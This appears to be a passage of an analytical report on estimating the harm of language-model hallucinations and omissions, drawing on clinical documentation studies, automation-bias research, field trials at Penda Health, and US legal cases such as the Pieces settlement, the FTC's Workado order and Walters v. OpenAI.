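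The most detailed example of doing both is *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), which tested software that writes a doctor's note from the transcript of a consultation. It reports 18 experiments, most of which varied the instructions or processing steps for GPT-4. Each experiment used 25 transcripts of primary care consultations, producing 450 notes and 12,999 sentences in total.

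Two doctors checked each note against its transcript and marked every unsupported sentence as a hallucination. They also checked the 49,590 transcript sentences for relevant information missing from the notes. An error was major if leaving it uncorrected could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and minor otherwise. A senior clinician with over 20 years' experience settled disagreements.

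| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 191 | 1,712 |
| Rate | 1.47% of note sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Major | 84 (44%) | 286 (16.7%) |

Asgari and colleagues emphasise that a hallucination was much more likely than an omission to be major. But omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. A hospital that looked only at hallucinations would therefore miss most of the major errors.

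The study divides hallucinations into four types. The 82 fabrications add information that isn't in the transcript. The 56 negations deny a clinically relevant fact, for example by recording that a patient has no allergies when the patient mentioned one. The 33 contextual errors mix up unrelated topics, and the 20 causal errors give an unsupported cause for a condition. Asgari and colleagues consider negations the most worrying, because a reader who wasn't at the consultation may be unable to tell which version is true.

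Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, the section that tells patients and colleagues what to do next. The paper reports 21% for the plan, 10.5% for the assessment and 5.2% for symptoms. These appear to be percentages of all 191 hallucinations, which would put about 40 of the 84 major ones in the plan. Williams, Bains and colleagues also found that hallucinations and inaccuracies clustered in the plan. The insurer should therefore check most carefully the part of an answer that tells a member what to do, such as whether to get approval before booking.

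The two studies differ on whether hallucinations are worse than omissions. In the emergency summaries, omissions had a higher average harm score than hallucinations, 0.67 against 0.42. Part of this gap arises because Williams, Bains and colleagues put statements that contradicted the original note into a separate category, "inaccuracies", which averaged 0.70. Combining hallucinations and inaccuracies gives about 0.47, still below the figure for omissions. About a third of the hallucinations came from GPT-4 filling in words that had been removed to protect patients' privacy, which wouldn't happen in a hospital using its own notes. Neither study can show which kind of error is worse in general, so the insurer has to grade both.

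#### What the 1.47% describes

The 1.47% figure is an average over all 18 experiments, and no hospital would use a system that behaved like the average. One experiment produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. Another was an attempt to repair notes that were already bad, and in a third, clinicians wrote the notes themselves. GPT-4 is also several generations old.

The choice between counting sentences and counting notes matters as much here as the choice of unit did for the legal systems. The 84 major hallucinations were in 0.65% of sentences, but if each was in a different note, they affected 19% of notes. In the study's version of the risk matrix, a likelihood below 1% is "very low" and one between 10% and 60% is "medium". For an error with considerable consequences, counting notes instead of sentences raises the NHS score from 2 to 3, which changes the risk from tolerable to undesirable.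 The likelihood bands are also too wide for comparing versions, since an error that fell from 50% of notes to 12% would stay in the same cell.

The 191 hallucinations behind the 1.47% rate could affect up to 42% of the 450 notes, so that rate is not necessarily better than the 42% of emergency summaries that contained a hallucination.

#### Whether the changes reduced serious errors

Asgari and colleagues report large improvements from changing the instructions. The table shows three of their comparisons, each with 25 notes per version.

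| Change | Hallucinations | Major omissions |
|---|---|---|
| More detailed rules on style and content | Major: 4 to 1 | 24 to 10 |
| Extracting a list of facts before writing the note | Major: 4 to 25 | 24 to 47 |
| Writing rules for notes in a fixed computer format | All: 4 to 3 | 61 to 0 |

The paper describes the fall from 4 to 1 as a 75% reduction in major hallucinations. Two equally good sets of instructions would produce a split at least that uneven about 38% of the time, so this is hardly evidence of an improvement. The fall from 4 to 3, reported as 25%, is even weaker evidence.

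The evidence on omissions is better. If omissions were independent, chance would produce a split as uneven as 24 to 10 only about 2% of the time, and chance can't plausibly explain a fall from 61 to 0. But omissions may not be independent, since one missed topic can account for several omitted sentences. The team also kept revising its instructions on the same consultations, so the gain might be smaller on new consultations. Even finding no major omissions in 25 notes is compatible with a rate of up to 11% of notes.

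Major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 when the system extracted facts before writing notes, although this step sounds like a way to make notes more accurate. By the same calculation, a rise this large would happen by chance about once in 10,000 comparisons. The company rejected the change. A test of 25 consultations is evidently large enough to detect a large increase in major hallucinations, although it is too small to confirm a modest reduction in rare errors.

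The paper also concludes that the best versions make fewer errors than people do. It bases this on an earlier study that found one error and four omissions per human-written note. That study didn't assess the effect on patient safety, so its figures presumably include minor errors, while the paper's headline claim is about major ones. Including minor omissions, the version with the more detailed rules made 84 omissions in 25 notes, or 3.4 per note, which is only slightly fewer than the four in human-written notes. The experiment in which clinicians wrote notes from the transcripts is a fairer comparison. Their notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions.

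All the authors worked for Tortus AI, which develops the software. Fifty doctors did the first round of labelling for £5 a note, but the company's senior clinicians reviewed the labels, and two of the authors scored the harm. Publishing the failed experiment counts in their favour. A hospital should still have its own clinicians grade a sample before relying on the results.

### Choosing the weights

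The insurer's comparison depends on the weight of 20. If *w* is the weight of a serious error, the two versions do equal harm when

8*w* + 72 = 10*w* + 40,

which gives *w* = 16. Below 16, B does less harm, and above 16, A does.

*Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which tests models that handle images as well as text, gives each test case a risk weight from 1 to 5. With a maximum weight of 5, A's harm would be 112 and B's 90, so B would score much better. That method also weights whole test cases, so a misspelled clinic name in an answer about cancer treatment would count as much as a false statement that the plan doesn't cover the treatment. The insurer should weight each error instead.

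An evaluator can start with how much money each error costs. If a wrong copayment costs a member $20 and an unapproved scan costs $1,200, the second error is 60 times as bad by this measure, and A is the better version. But a delayed cancer diagnosis has no obvious price, and people will disagree about what price to give it. ISO notes that how people see a risk also depends on factors such as whether they chose to take it and whether it falls on a vulnerable group.

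The product team shouldn't set the weights alone, because it wants to launch B and a low weight helps its case. Claims staff, clinicians and members should help set them before anyone sees the results. Publishing the break-even weight, here 16, also lets readers who would have chosen a different weight draw their own conclusions.

The insurer could avoid most of this argument by not trading serious errors against minor ones. It would accept B only if serious errors did not increase by more than a small margin, however many minor errors B avoided. I think this is the better rule when an error could damage someone's health, because sparing 20 members a wrong phone number does not make up for one member missing treatment.

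Either rule needs far more data than the insurer has. If A and B were equally likely to make serious errors, they would still differ by at least as much as 8 against 10 about four times in five. If the two versions have no serious errors in common, the 95% interval for the difference over a month of 50,000 questions runs from roughly 320 fewer serious errors with B to 520 more. On the same assumption, the insurer would need about 5,900 questions to detect a halving of A's serious errors. It could use fewer if it tested extra questions on topics where serious errors are likely, such as approval and cancer treatment, and then reweighted the results.

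### When graders disagree about severity

Small disagreements between graders can also change the result. If the graders rated one of A's 72 minor errors as serious, A's weighted harm would rise from 232 to 251, which is higher than B's.

Reviewers who agree that an error exists may still disagree about how serious it is. In the emergency study, pairs of reviewers initially agreed on 92% to 96% of judgements about whether there was an error, but a single physician scored the harm, so nobody knows whether a colleague would have given the same scores. Asgari and colleagues had two doctors grade each note but don't report how often the doctors agreed. In Bednarczyk and colleagues' review, only four of the 20 studies that used human graders reported any measure of agreement.

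At least two people should therefore grade the severity of each error independently, without knowing which version made it. The insurer can then calculate each version's weighted harm separately for each grader. If A has the lower weighted harm with one person's grades and B has the lower with another's, the test hasn't shown that either version is safer.

### The same error can hurt one person more than another

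The severity of an error depends on who receives the answer as well as on its content. A surprise $300 bill is a nuisance to a member with savings, but it might lead a member without savings to cancel their next appointment.

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, tried to measure this for health and financial advice. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro general questions based on Reddit posts. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary users with low, medium or high vulnerability, considering factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. The language model o3 then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a user with one of these profiles.

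The answers scored about 5 (safe) without a user profile. The same answers scored about 3 (somewhat unsafe) for highly vulnerable users and 5 or 6 for users with low vulnerability. This pattern held for all three models and both subjects.

In a second experiment, the questions included up to five facts about the user. This raised the score for highly vulnerable users from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score from a grader who knew nothing about them. Users who mention their circumstances may get somewhat safer answers, but an evaluator also needs to know those circumstances.

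Kempermann and colleagues didn't check o3's ratings against those of human experts, and they advise caution about the exact numbers. A grading model given details of a user's debts and illness may lower its score partly because the profile suggests that a lower score is expected. The study also rated advice in general, which can be unsafe for someone even if every statement in it is true. The study is reasonable evidence that grading for an average user misses some risk, but it doesn't measure how much more harm hallucinations do to vulnerable people.

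The insurer can estimate that from its own membership. Suppose a surprise bill of $300 is a minor harm (weight 1) to 90% of members and a serious one (weight 20) to the other 10%. The bill's average weight is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9, instead of 1. If 30 of A's minor errors and 10 of B's would lead to such a bill, A's weighted harm rises from 232 to 289 and B's from 240 to 259, so B now does less harm than A. The insurer should also report results for vulnerable members separately, because a version that is safer on average could still be worse for them.

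## Whether errors reach people and cause harm

Even a serious error may cause no harm, because the member may spot it, ring the clinic to check or never book the scan. A version that makes more serious errors can therefore still harm fewer people.

### From error to harm

The expected number of people harmed is:

requests × serious error rate × share of errors missed × share of missed errors that someone acts on

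Multiplying this by the average consequence, for example in dollars, gives the total harm. Suppose version B links each statement to the plan section it came from, and the links help members catch more of its errors. At 50,000 questions a month, the insurer might have:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious error rate | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Serious errors | 400 | 500 |
| Share missed | 70% | 50% |
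| Share of missed errors acted on | 30% | 30% |
| Members harmed | 84 | 75 |

If each harmed member loses $1,200, A costs members about $101,000 a month and B costs them $90,000.

The insurer can count requests in its logs and take the error rates from the paired test, in which A made 8 serious errors per 1,000 questions and B made 10. The two shares describe what members do, which system tests can't measure, so the insurer needs evidence from user studies to estimate them.

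B's advantage depends on those shares being right. If members miss 56% of B's errors instead of 50%, B harms as many people as A. If the links make members more trusting and they act on 34% of the errors they miss, B harms 85 people. A study that shows each participant one error would need about 90 participants per version to distinguish a missed share of 70% from one of 50%, but about 550 per version to show that B's missed share is below 56%.

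Yu and colleagues propose a similar multiplication for turning a benchmark failure rate into deployment risk. Their example estimates what copyright violations by GPT-4 Turbo might cost a company in a year:

| Factor | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Benchmark failure rate | 0.6% |
| Share of queries that try to provoke the failure | 1% |
| Share of failures that lead to legal action | 0.2% |
| Queries a year on a medium-sized platform | 3.6 million |
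| Average damages | $31,591 |

Multiplying the factors gives about $13,600 a year. Yu and colleagues round them to powers of ten, get roughly $10,000, and call the result illustrative. The 1% is probably too high, because it covers all attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and only some of those concern copyright.

The formula also estimates what the company might pay, which can differ greatly from the harm to users. A member who goes without treatment because of a false answer and never complains costs the insurer nothing. For its purpose, the insurer should replace the rate of legal action with the share of errors that go unnoticed and the share that people act on.

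The number of users can greatly affect total harm, as in Yu and colleagues' second example, about teenagers who ask chatbots about mental health. In suicide-attempt scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the study's "good" standard 12.5% of the time. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. In the same way, if members like B's links and start asking 60,000 questions a month, B will harm 90 members a month, more than A does now, even though each question is less likely to lead to harm. Some of those members would otherwise have phoned staff, who also make mistakes, so the insurer should compare harm per question as well as total harm.

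### When the factors depend on one another

The multiplication works only if the insurer measures each share on the errors that remain after the previous step. Suppose half of A's 400 serious errors are false assurances that a scan needs no approval. Members miss 90% of these and act on 50% of the ones they miss, so 90 people are harmed. The other half are wrong figures for large bills. Members miss 50% of these and act on 10% of the ones they miss, which harms 10 people and brings the total to 100. Averaging the shares across both kinds of error first gives 70% and 30%, and a total of only 84. The insurer should do the calculation separately for each kind of error and add up the results.

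The first AI Consult tool at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, used GPT-4o to comment on a clinician's notes when the clinician pressed a button. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 of these consultations from July to September 2024. The tool gave potentially harmful advice in 115 of them, and in 67 of those the reviewers found at least part of that advice in the final notes. That is more than the roughly 43 expected from how often clinicians changed their notes in response to the tool, which was 38% of all consultations.

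Perhaps harmful advice was easier to adopt because it often gave specifics, such as the name of an unsuitable drug. Some clinicians may also have already been planning the same treatment. Follow-up reviews found that no patient was harmed.

The review found hallucinations in 50 responses, so at least 65 of the 115 harmful ones contained none. Many recommended an unsuitable drug or left out an important possible diagnosis. A hallucination rate would have been a poor measure of how much bad advice reached the notes.

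### How often reviewers catch errors

Many organisations have an employee read each draft before it goes out. How much protection this gives depends heavily on the kind of error.

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a randomised trial in a children's emergency department. Doctors wrote discharge documents either from a standard template or by editing a language model's draft, and the researchers analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts. The doctors removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements the model added, but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it expanded wrongly. A doctor who has just seen the child will notice an invented finding, but a wrong expansion can look like part of the record. Penda's first tool also occasionally expanded abbreviations wrongly, for example turning "FGC" ("fair general condition") into "female genital circumcision".

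None of the 117 final records contained an error that the trial's assessors rated seriously consequential. Because only 58 of the records were AI-assisted, this result is compatible with a true rate of such errors of up to about 5% in AI-assisted records. Families understood the documents equally well in both groups.

Another emergency department study, *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, audited 50 drafts and found one fabrication, a mention of a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Six doctors each edited that draft, and all but the least experienced removed the false statement. The audit also found six omissions. When the same doctors wrote notes by hand, they left out the same items 58% of the time, so most of the omissions were probably unimportant.

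The most encouraging figure comes from notes made with older speech-recognition software, in which human checking cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to the review *For the record*. Those errors may be easier to catch than a language model's, because a misheard word often makes a sentence read strangely, whereas a language model's mistakes usually read well. Omissions may be particularly hard to spot, according to the same review, because the reader has to notice what isn't there.

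Organisations sometimes measure human review by how much text reviewers change, which is easy to count but is weak evidence of how many errors they miss. Doctors in the children's trial edited 48 of the 58 drafts but left most of the wrong abbreviations in place. A low edit rate can mean that a draft is good or that nobody has read it properly. In a pilot on 100 hospital admissions at NYU Langone, junior doctors changed a smaller share of AI-written summaries than of physician-written ones, but senior doctors then found more inaccuracies in the AI-written summaries (Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*).

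#### Adding a second check

Suppose the insurer has staff review every answer from version B. Half of B's 500 serious errors are obvious and half are subtle. Members miss 20% of the obvious errors and 80% of the subtle ones, or 50% overall. If staff catch 82% of the obvious errors and 27% of the subtle ones, as in the children's trial, about 227 errors remain. Most of these are subtle, so members miss 68% of them and 46 members are harmed. Using the original 50% miss rate would give an estimate of only 34.

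The staff review still prevents 29 of the 75 harms, but it takes 833 hours a month at one minute per answer. The insurer could get much of the benefit by reviewing only answers about approval and expensive treatment, if that is where most serious errors occur.

### Over-reliance

People who use an automated system may stop checking it, a tendency known as automation bias. Researchers first described it in aviation, long before language models.

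The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
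| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Part of the fall may come from losing a helpful hint, since the comparison is with correct suggestions. But wrong advice can also leave people worse off than no advice. In a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, incorrect AI recommendations reduced diagnostic accuracy to significantly below its level without AI.

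Experience with the subject seems to help people avoid relying too much on a language model. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, tested reliance on a language model's estimates of breast cancer risk. The odds of over-reliance were about 90% lower for trainees at the higher of two levels of training. With so few participants, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

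These results suggest that the insurer's figures of 50% and 70% could be optimistic. Its members know less about health plans than radiologists know about mammograms, and they asked the assistant because they didn't know the answer. But a member facing a $1,200 bill has a stronger reason to check than a volunteer in an experiment does.

Over-reliance can also undo part of an improvement. If A's frequent small mistakes keep members alert and B's answers are nearly always right, members may check B less. The insurer can't assume that members will miss the same share of errors with B as they did with A.

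### Whether links and warnings change behaviour

The least certain number in the insurer's example is the fall from 70% to 50% in the share of serious errors that members miss. The links would have to expose 29% of the serious errors that members now miss. A link can expose an error only if the linked passage contradicts the answer, and a passage from last year's plan won't. If half of the passages contradict the answer, 57% of the members given those links would have to open the link, read the passage and notice the conflict.

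*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that showing the reasons for an AI recommendation does not consistently reduce over-reliance, and sometimes increases trust in wrong recommendations. A link to a source could have the same effect if members see it as proof and don't open it. The review also reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to check, so a link to the exact sentence about MRI approval should work better than a link to a 90-page plan.

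Warnings can change behaviour, but people often ignore them. Penda's second version of AI Consult checks clinicians' notes automatically and shows a red pop-up when it detects a serious problem. The clinician has to acknowledge the pop-up but can leave the notes unchanged. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians who saw the alerts with colleagues for whom the tool ran silently. In the first month, clinicians who saw the alerts left only slightly fewer serious problems unresolved. Their rate of unresolved problems fell substantially after Penda started coaching clinicians and showing them how they compared with their peers.

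A later trial in the same clinics, without added incentives, included a review of 1,000 red alerts. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. An expert panel judged 92% of the alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate.

These alerts warn clinicians about their own work, so they are only indirect evidence about warnings on an AI's answers. They still suggest that the insurer should use warnings sparingly, because Korom and colleagues found in testing that clinicians may start to ignore alerts that appear too often. A notice under every reply saying that AI can make mistakes doesn't help members decide which reply to check.

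To test its links before launch, the insurer could mix serious errors from B's test with a larger number of correct answers and show them to a few hundred members who have a decision to make, such as whether to book a scan. Only half would see links. The insurer would record who opened a link, who noticed the error and what each member decided, then tell everyone which answers were wrong. It should also count the correct answers that members rejected, since a member who doubts a correct answer may put off treatment.

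In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) used virtual patients to test whether a diagnostic tool improved doctors' diagnoses and whether doctors relied on it too much. They did this before doctors used the tool with real patients.

### What field studies have measured

Studies of deployed tools have measured errors in text, errors by clinicians and outcomes for patients. Good results on one of these measures don't guarantee good results on the next.

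According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), a 2026 preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues measured errors in text written by a tool built into the patient records of a seven-hospital health system. The tool wrote 706 summaries, using an average of 5.8% of the notes available for each patient. An automatic detector split 671 of the summaries into 40,452 small claims and flagged 11.79% of them as hallucinations, or about seven per summary.

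The researchers had checked the detector against physicians on 295 claims from five summaries, and it agreed with them on 97%. If all the disagreements were in the same direction, the true rate could be from about 9% to 15%. Five summaries also may not represent the rest. The reported results don't show how many of the errors were serious or whether any affected a patient's care. Although 97.8% of the clinicians surveyed found the tool easy to use, only 45.9% were comfortable relying on it with little checking.

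Penda's second version of AI Consult provides the better test of harm because researchers studied its effects on patients. In the 2025 study, Penda randomly gave the tool to half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. The study's stated total is 39,849 visits, though its two groups add up to 39,579. Independent physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In a later trial, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinicians at 16 clinics and followed their patients for 14 days (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*).

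| Study | What it measured | Result with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues | Clinicians' errors, judged from notes | 16% fewer diagnostic and 13% fewer treatment errors |
| Korom and colleagues | Patients who said they weren't feeling better | 3.8%, against 4.3% without it (not significant) |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | 74% higher odds |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2%, against 2.0% without it (not significant) |

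The 2025 result is good evidence that the notes improved but weaker evidence that care improved, because the tool also prompted clinicians to write fuller notes, and a rater who sees only the notes can't always tell better care from better documentation. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

In the trial, the raw treatment failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the two groups had different proportions of patients from each clinic. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a 95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. In absolute terms, this means between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. The tool may have a modest benefit or none, and a large benefit is unlikely.

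Better notes therefore did not detectably improve patients' health. One likely reason is that treatment failed for only about one patient in 50 even without the tool, which left little room to improve. Similarly, an insurer might halve its assistant's errors and see no change in surprise bills if members were already catching most of those errors.

### What studies before launch can miss

Serious harms are usually too rare for a trial to measure reliably. Penda's trial recorded 33 hospital admissions and deaths among more than 9,000 patients, and an independent review linked none of them to the tool. The trial would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in such events. The insurer would likewise need about 770,000 questions for each version to confirm by direct observation that B harms 75 members per 50,000 questions and A harms 84. That is 15 months of its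 entire traffic for each version, so before launch the insurer has to estimate harm from the separate factors.

Short trials also miss harms that take time or depend on the season. For ten weeks, 11 doctors at Stanford used an AI tool that drafted summaries of hospital stays, TechTarget reports. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes the summaries as safe, with rare errors. A ten-week pilot of the insurer's assistant in autumn would end before the plans change in January, when outdated documents cause the most trouble. It would also be too short to show whether members check its answers less as they get used to it.

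People may check more carefully when they know they are being studied. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot of software that writes notes by listening to appointments. In the pilot, 31 doctors produced 7,545 notes and filled in an error survey for 356 of them. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* reports that the doctors found hallucinations in 11.5% of the surveyed notes, and in 5.3% they found errors that could cause serious harm if uncorrected. If the 5.3% held for all the notes, about 400 would have contained such an error. The survey gave doctors a reason to look for mistakes, and nobody knows how many they caught in the other 7,189 notes.

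Finally, user surveys, like complaints, miss errors that users don't notice. In a trial of similar software, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47% of the staff who answered a survey said they had seen hallucinations. The other 53% may have had accurate notes or may have missed the errors. Reporting can also decline as a tool becomes routine. Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, describes a hospital assistant for which the volume of feedback fell even as use grew from 28 users in a one-month pilot to 1,028 over the next five months.

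The insurer already runs version A and holds its members' claims, so it could find serious errors in a sample of A's old answers, then check whether those members went on to have a scan without approval. At A's error rate, finding 100 serious errors would require grading about 12,500 random answers, or fewer if the insurer focused on questions about approval. Members who were wrongly told that a treatment wasn't covered and went without it would have no claim for it, so the insurer would have to phone members who got that answer and ask.

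## What laws, regulators and standards ask for

Neither American nor EU law sets a maximum hallucination rate, and for most uses neither requires a company to prove before launch that a new system hallucinates less than the old one. American law mainly matters once a company advertises its system's accuracy or someone sues over a false answer. EU law includes accuracy requirements for some systems, but they don't apply yet. Voluntary standards require more in some areas.

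### The Pieces settlement in Texas

In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending the company patient data in real time. According to the Texas Attorney General's press release (2024), Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. Investigators found that its metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals about how safe the products were.

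Pieces also advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001%, as Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports. That is the same limit it claimed for severe hallucinations, 1 in 100,000. A hospital would need the definitions of both terms to know how they differ.

A hospital would also need to know whether the rate was per summary or per factual claim. By then Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries. If the rate was per summary, it allowed for up to about 54 severe hallucinations among them. If it was per factual claim, and each summary made about 60 claims, as in the seven-hospital study of a similar tool, it allowed for up to about 3,240.

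The settlement is an assurance of voluntary compliance, a set of promises that a company makes to the attorney general, usually to avoid a lawsuit. Pieces paid nothing and denied any wrongdoing. It told the HIPAA Journal that it had accurately stated its hallucination rate, and that the assurance lasts five years but the attorney general can end it after one. It also said the press release misrepresented the agreement. The words "likely inaccurate" appear in the press release but not in the assurance, and the release gives no measured rate to compare with the advertised one. No court has ruled on whether the advertised rate was accurate.

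The assurance requires Pieces, whenever it advertises a metric for its generative AI products, either to disclose what the metric means and how it calculates it, or to have an independent auditor substantiate the product's performance and keep its advertising consistent with the findings. Pieces must also tell customers how its products could cause harm, and make sure hospital staff understand how far to rely on them.

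The first option, disclosure, is weaker than it may sound. It lets a hospital see whether "severe" covers a wrong drug dose, and whether Pieces graded close to the 300,000 error-free outputs needed to support such a claim. But someone at the hospital has to check, and the assurance doesn't specify how large or representative a test must be. The assurance also binds only Pieces.

### Advertising claims need evidence first

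A rule that covers most American advertisers is much older. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, requires a company to have a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before it publishes the claim. The policy statement from the FTC (1984) lists what determines how much evidence is reasonable:

- the type of claim and the product;
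- the consequences if the claim is false, and the benefits if it is true;
- the cost of gathering the evidence;
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable.

An advertisement that mentions its evidence has to meet a stricter standard. The company must have at least the level of proof that the advertisement states or implies. If a vendor tells insurers that "tests show 40% fewer hallucinations", the insurers could reasonably take this to mean fewer hallucinations in the product they are buying. A benchmark score for the underlying model would then be poor support, even if the vendor reported it correctly.

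A vendor also has to have the evidence before it makes the claim. If it advertises in January and finishes its test in March, it has broken the rule even if the test proves the claim true. The FTC says a complaint is often inappropriate in such a case, but the decision is at its discretion, so the vendor can't count on avoiding one.

This rule applies more clearly to a vendor than to the insurer. Federal law limits the FTC's power over the business of insurance where states already regulate it, so state regulators mostly oversee the insurer's own advertising. The rule also applies only when a company makes a claim, so the insurer has nothing to substantiate if it replaces version A with version B without telling anyone that B is more accurate.

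#### The Workado order

The FTC applied the rule to an AI accuracy figure in 2025. Workado sold a detector for AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) summarises the complaint, which alleged that the model behind the detector had learned to classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy. In testing, the detector was about 53% accurate on AI-generated text that wasn't academic.

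The detector is a different kind of product from the insurer's assistant, but the company is accused of a familiar fault, advertising a figure for all kinds of text when its model suited only one.

The FTC's 53% figure is also ambiguous. According to the analysis, it covers only AI-generated text. If so, it is the detector's sensitivity and doesn't show how often the detector wrongly flagged human writing as AI-generated. The FTC's announcement instead describes it as accuracy on "general-purpose content", which might include human writing. An official said in announcing the case that the detector "did no better than a coin toss", but a detector that caught 53% of AI text and almost never flagged human writing would do much better than that. On either reading, the result is far below 98%.

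Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued on 21 August 2025, forbids the company from making claims about how well its detectors work without "competent and reliable evidence", meaning evidence that qualified people have gathered and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts. The order imposes no fine, but each violation of it could cost the company up to $53,088.

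Its most useful part for other companies is the list of records that Workado must keep about any test it relies on:

- the test protocol, and the reasons for choosing its methods and metrics;
- the test data and where they came from;
- the steps taken to keep training data out of the test;
- the reasons why the test data suit the product's expected uses;
- the statistical analysis, including preliminary results.

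Workado must also keep any evidence against its claims, including customer complaints. If an organisation kept the same records for a hallucination test, an outsider could check most of the premises behind the likelihood claim. The list of required records doesn't include how often graders agreed or what the product was compared with.

Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to also require independent testing. The FTC declined, replying that evidence "can include independent testing" but that the order already dealt with the conduct in the complaint. Customers may never see the evidence. The FTC's earlier analysis described a duty to post a summary online within a day of making a claim, but the final order does not include one.

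#### Errors and claims about errors

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy and took comments until the end of that month. The proposal covers companies that secretly distort their systems' answers for ideological reasons, and does not call for fewer hallucinations (FTC, 2026). It distinguishes such distortion from hallucinations, which result from technical and resource limits and do not by themselves raise concerns under the FTC's main consumer protection power, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026).

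The FTC's proposed policy statement on AI accuracy would not excuse false advertising about hallucinations. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) contrasts the proposal with earlier cases about what AI products can do. In one of these, the FTC alleged that DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer", had never tested whether its chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's. If the FTC adopts the statement as proposed, a vendor whose product hallucinates in 5% of answers will not break an FTC rule for that reason alone, but it could if it advertises a rate of 1%.

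### When someone sues over a false answer

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court decided whether OpenAI was legally at fault for a hallucination. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit about firearms. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a summary that falsely alleged that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been involved in embezzlement. Walters sued for defamation, and in May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

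Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, explains that the court gave three independent reasons for ruling in OpenAI's favor. One was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact. Riehl hadn't believed it, and established within 90 minutes that it was false, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. Another reason was that Walters could not recover damages, because he had conceded that the statement did no actual harm.

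The court's remaining reason concerned fault, and it drew on evidence about hallucinations. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in trying to reduce mistaken output, and Walters offered no expert to dispute this. The court found that OpenAI had taken reasonable care because it made those efforts and gave users "robust and recurrent warnings" (quoted in Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*). The court rejected Walters's argument that releasing a chatbot known to make false statements was itself negligent, because that would make OpenAI liable for every such error however careful it had been. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) notes that Georgia's defamation law requires at least negligence.

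The ruling suggests that a record of working to reduce hallucinations can help a company in court. But the evidence was about the company's effort, and a company can try harder than its rivals and still have a system that hallucinates often. A better-prepared plaintiff could ask for the hallucination rate, or for proof that the warnings changed what users did. The decision also comes from a single trial court, so other courts don't have to follow it.

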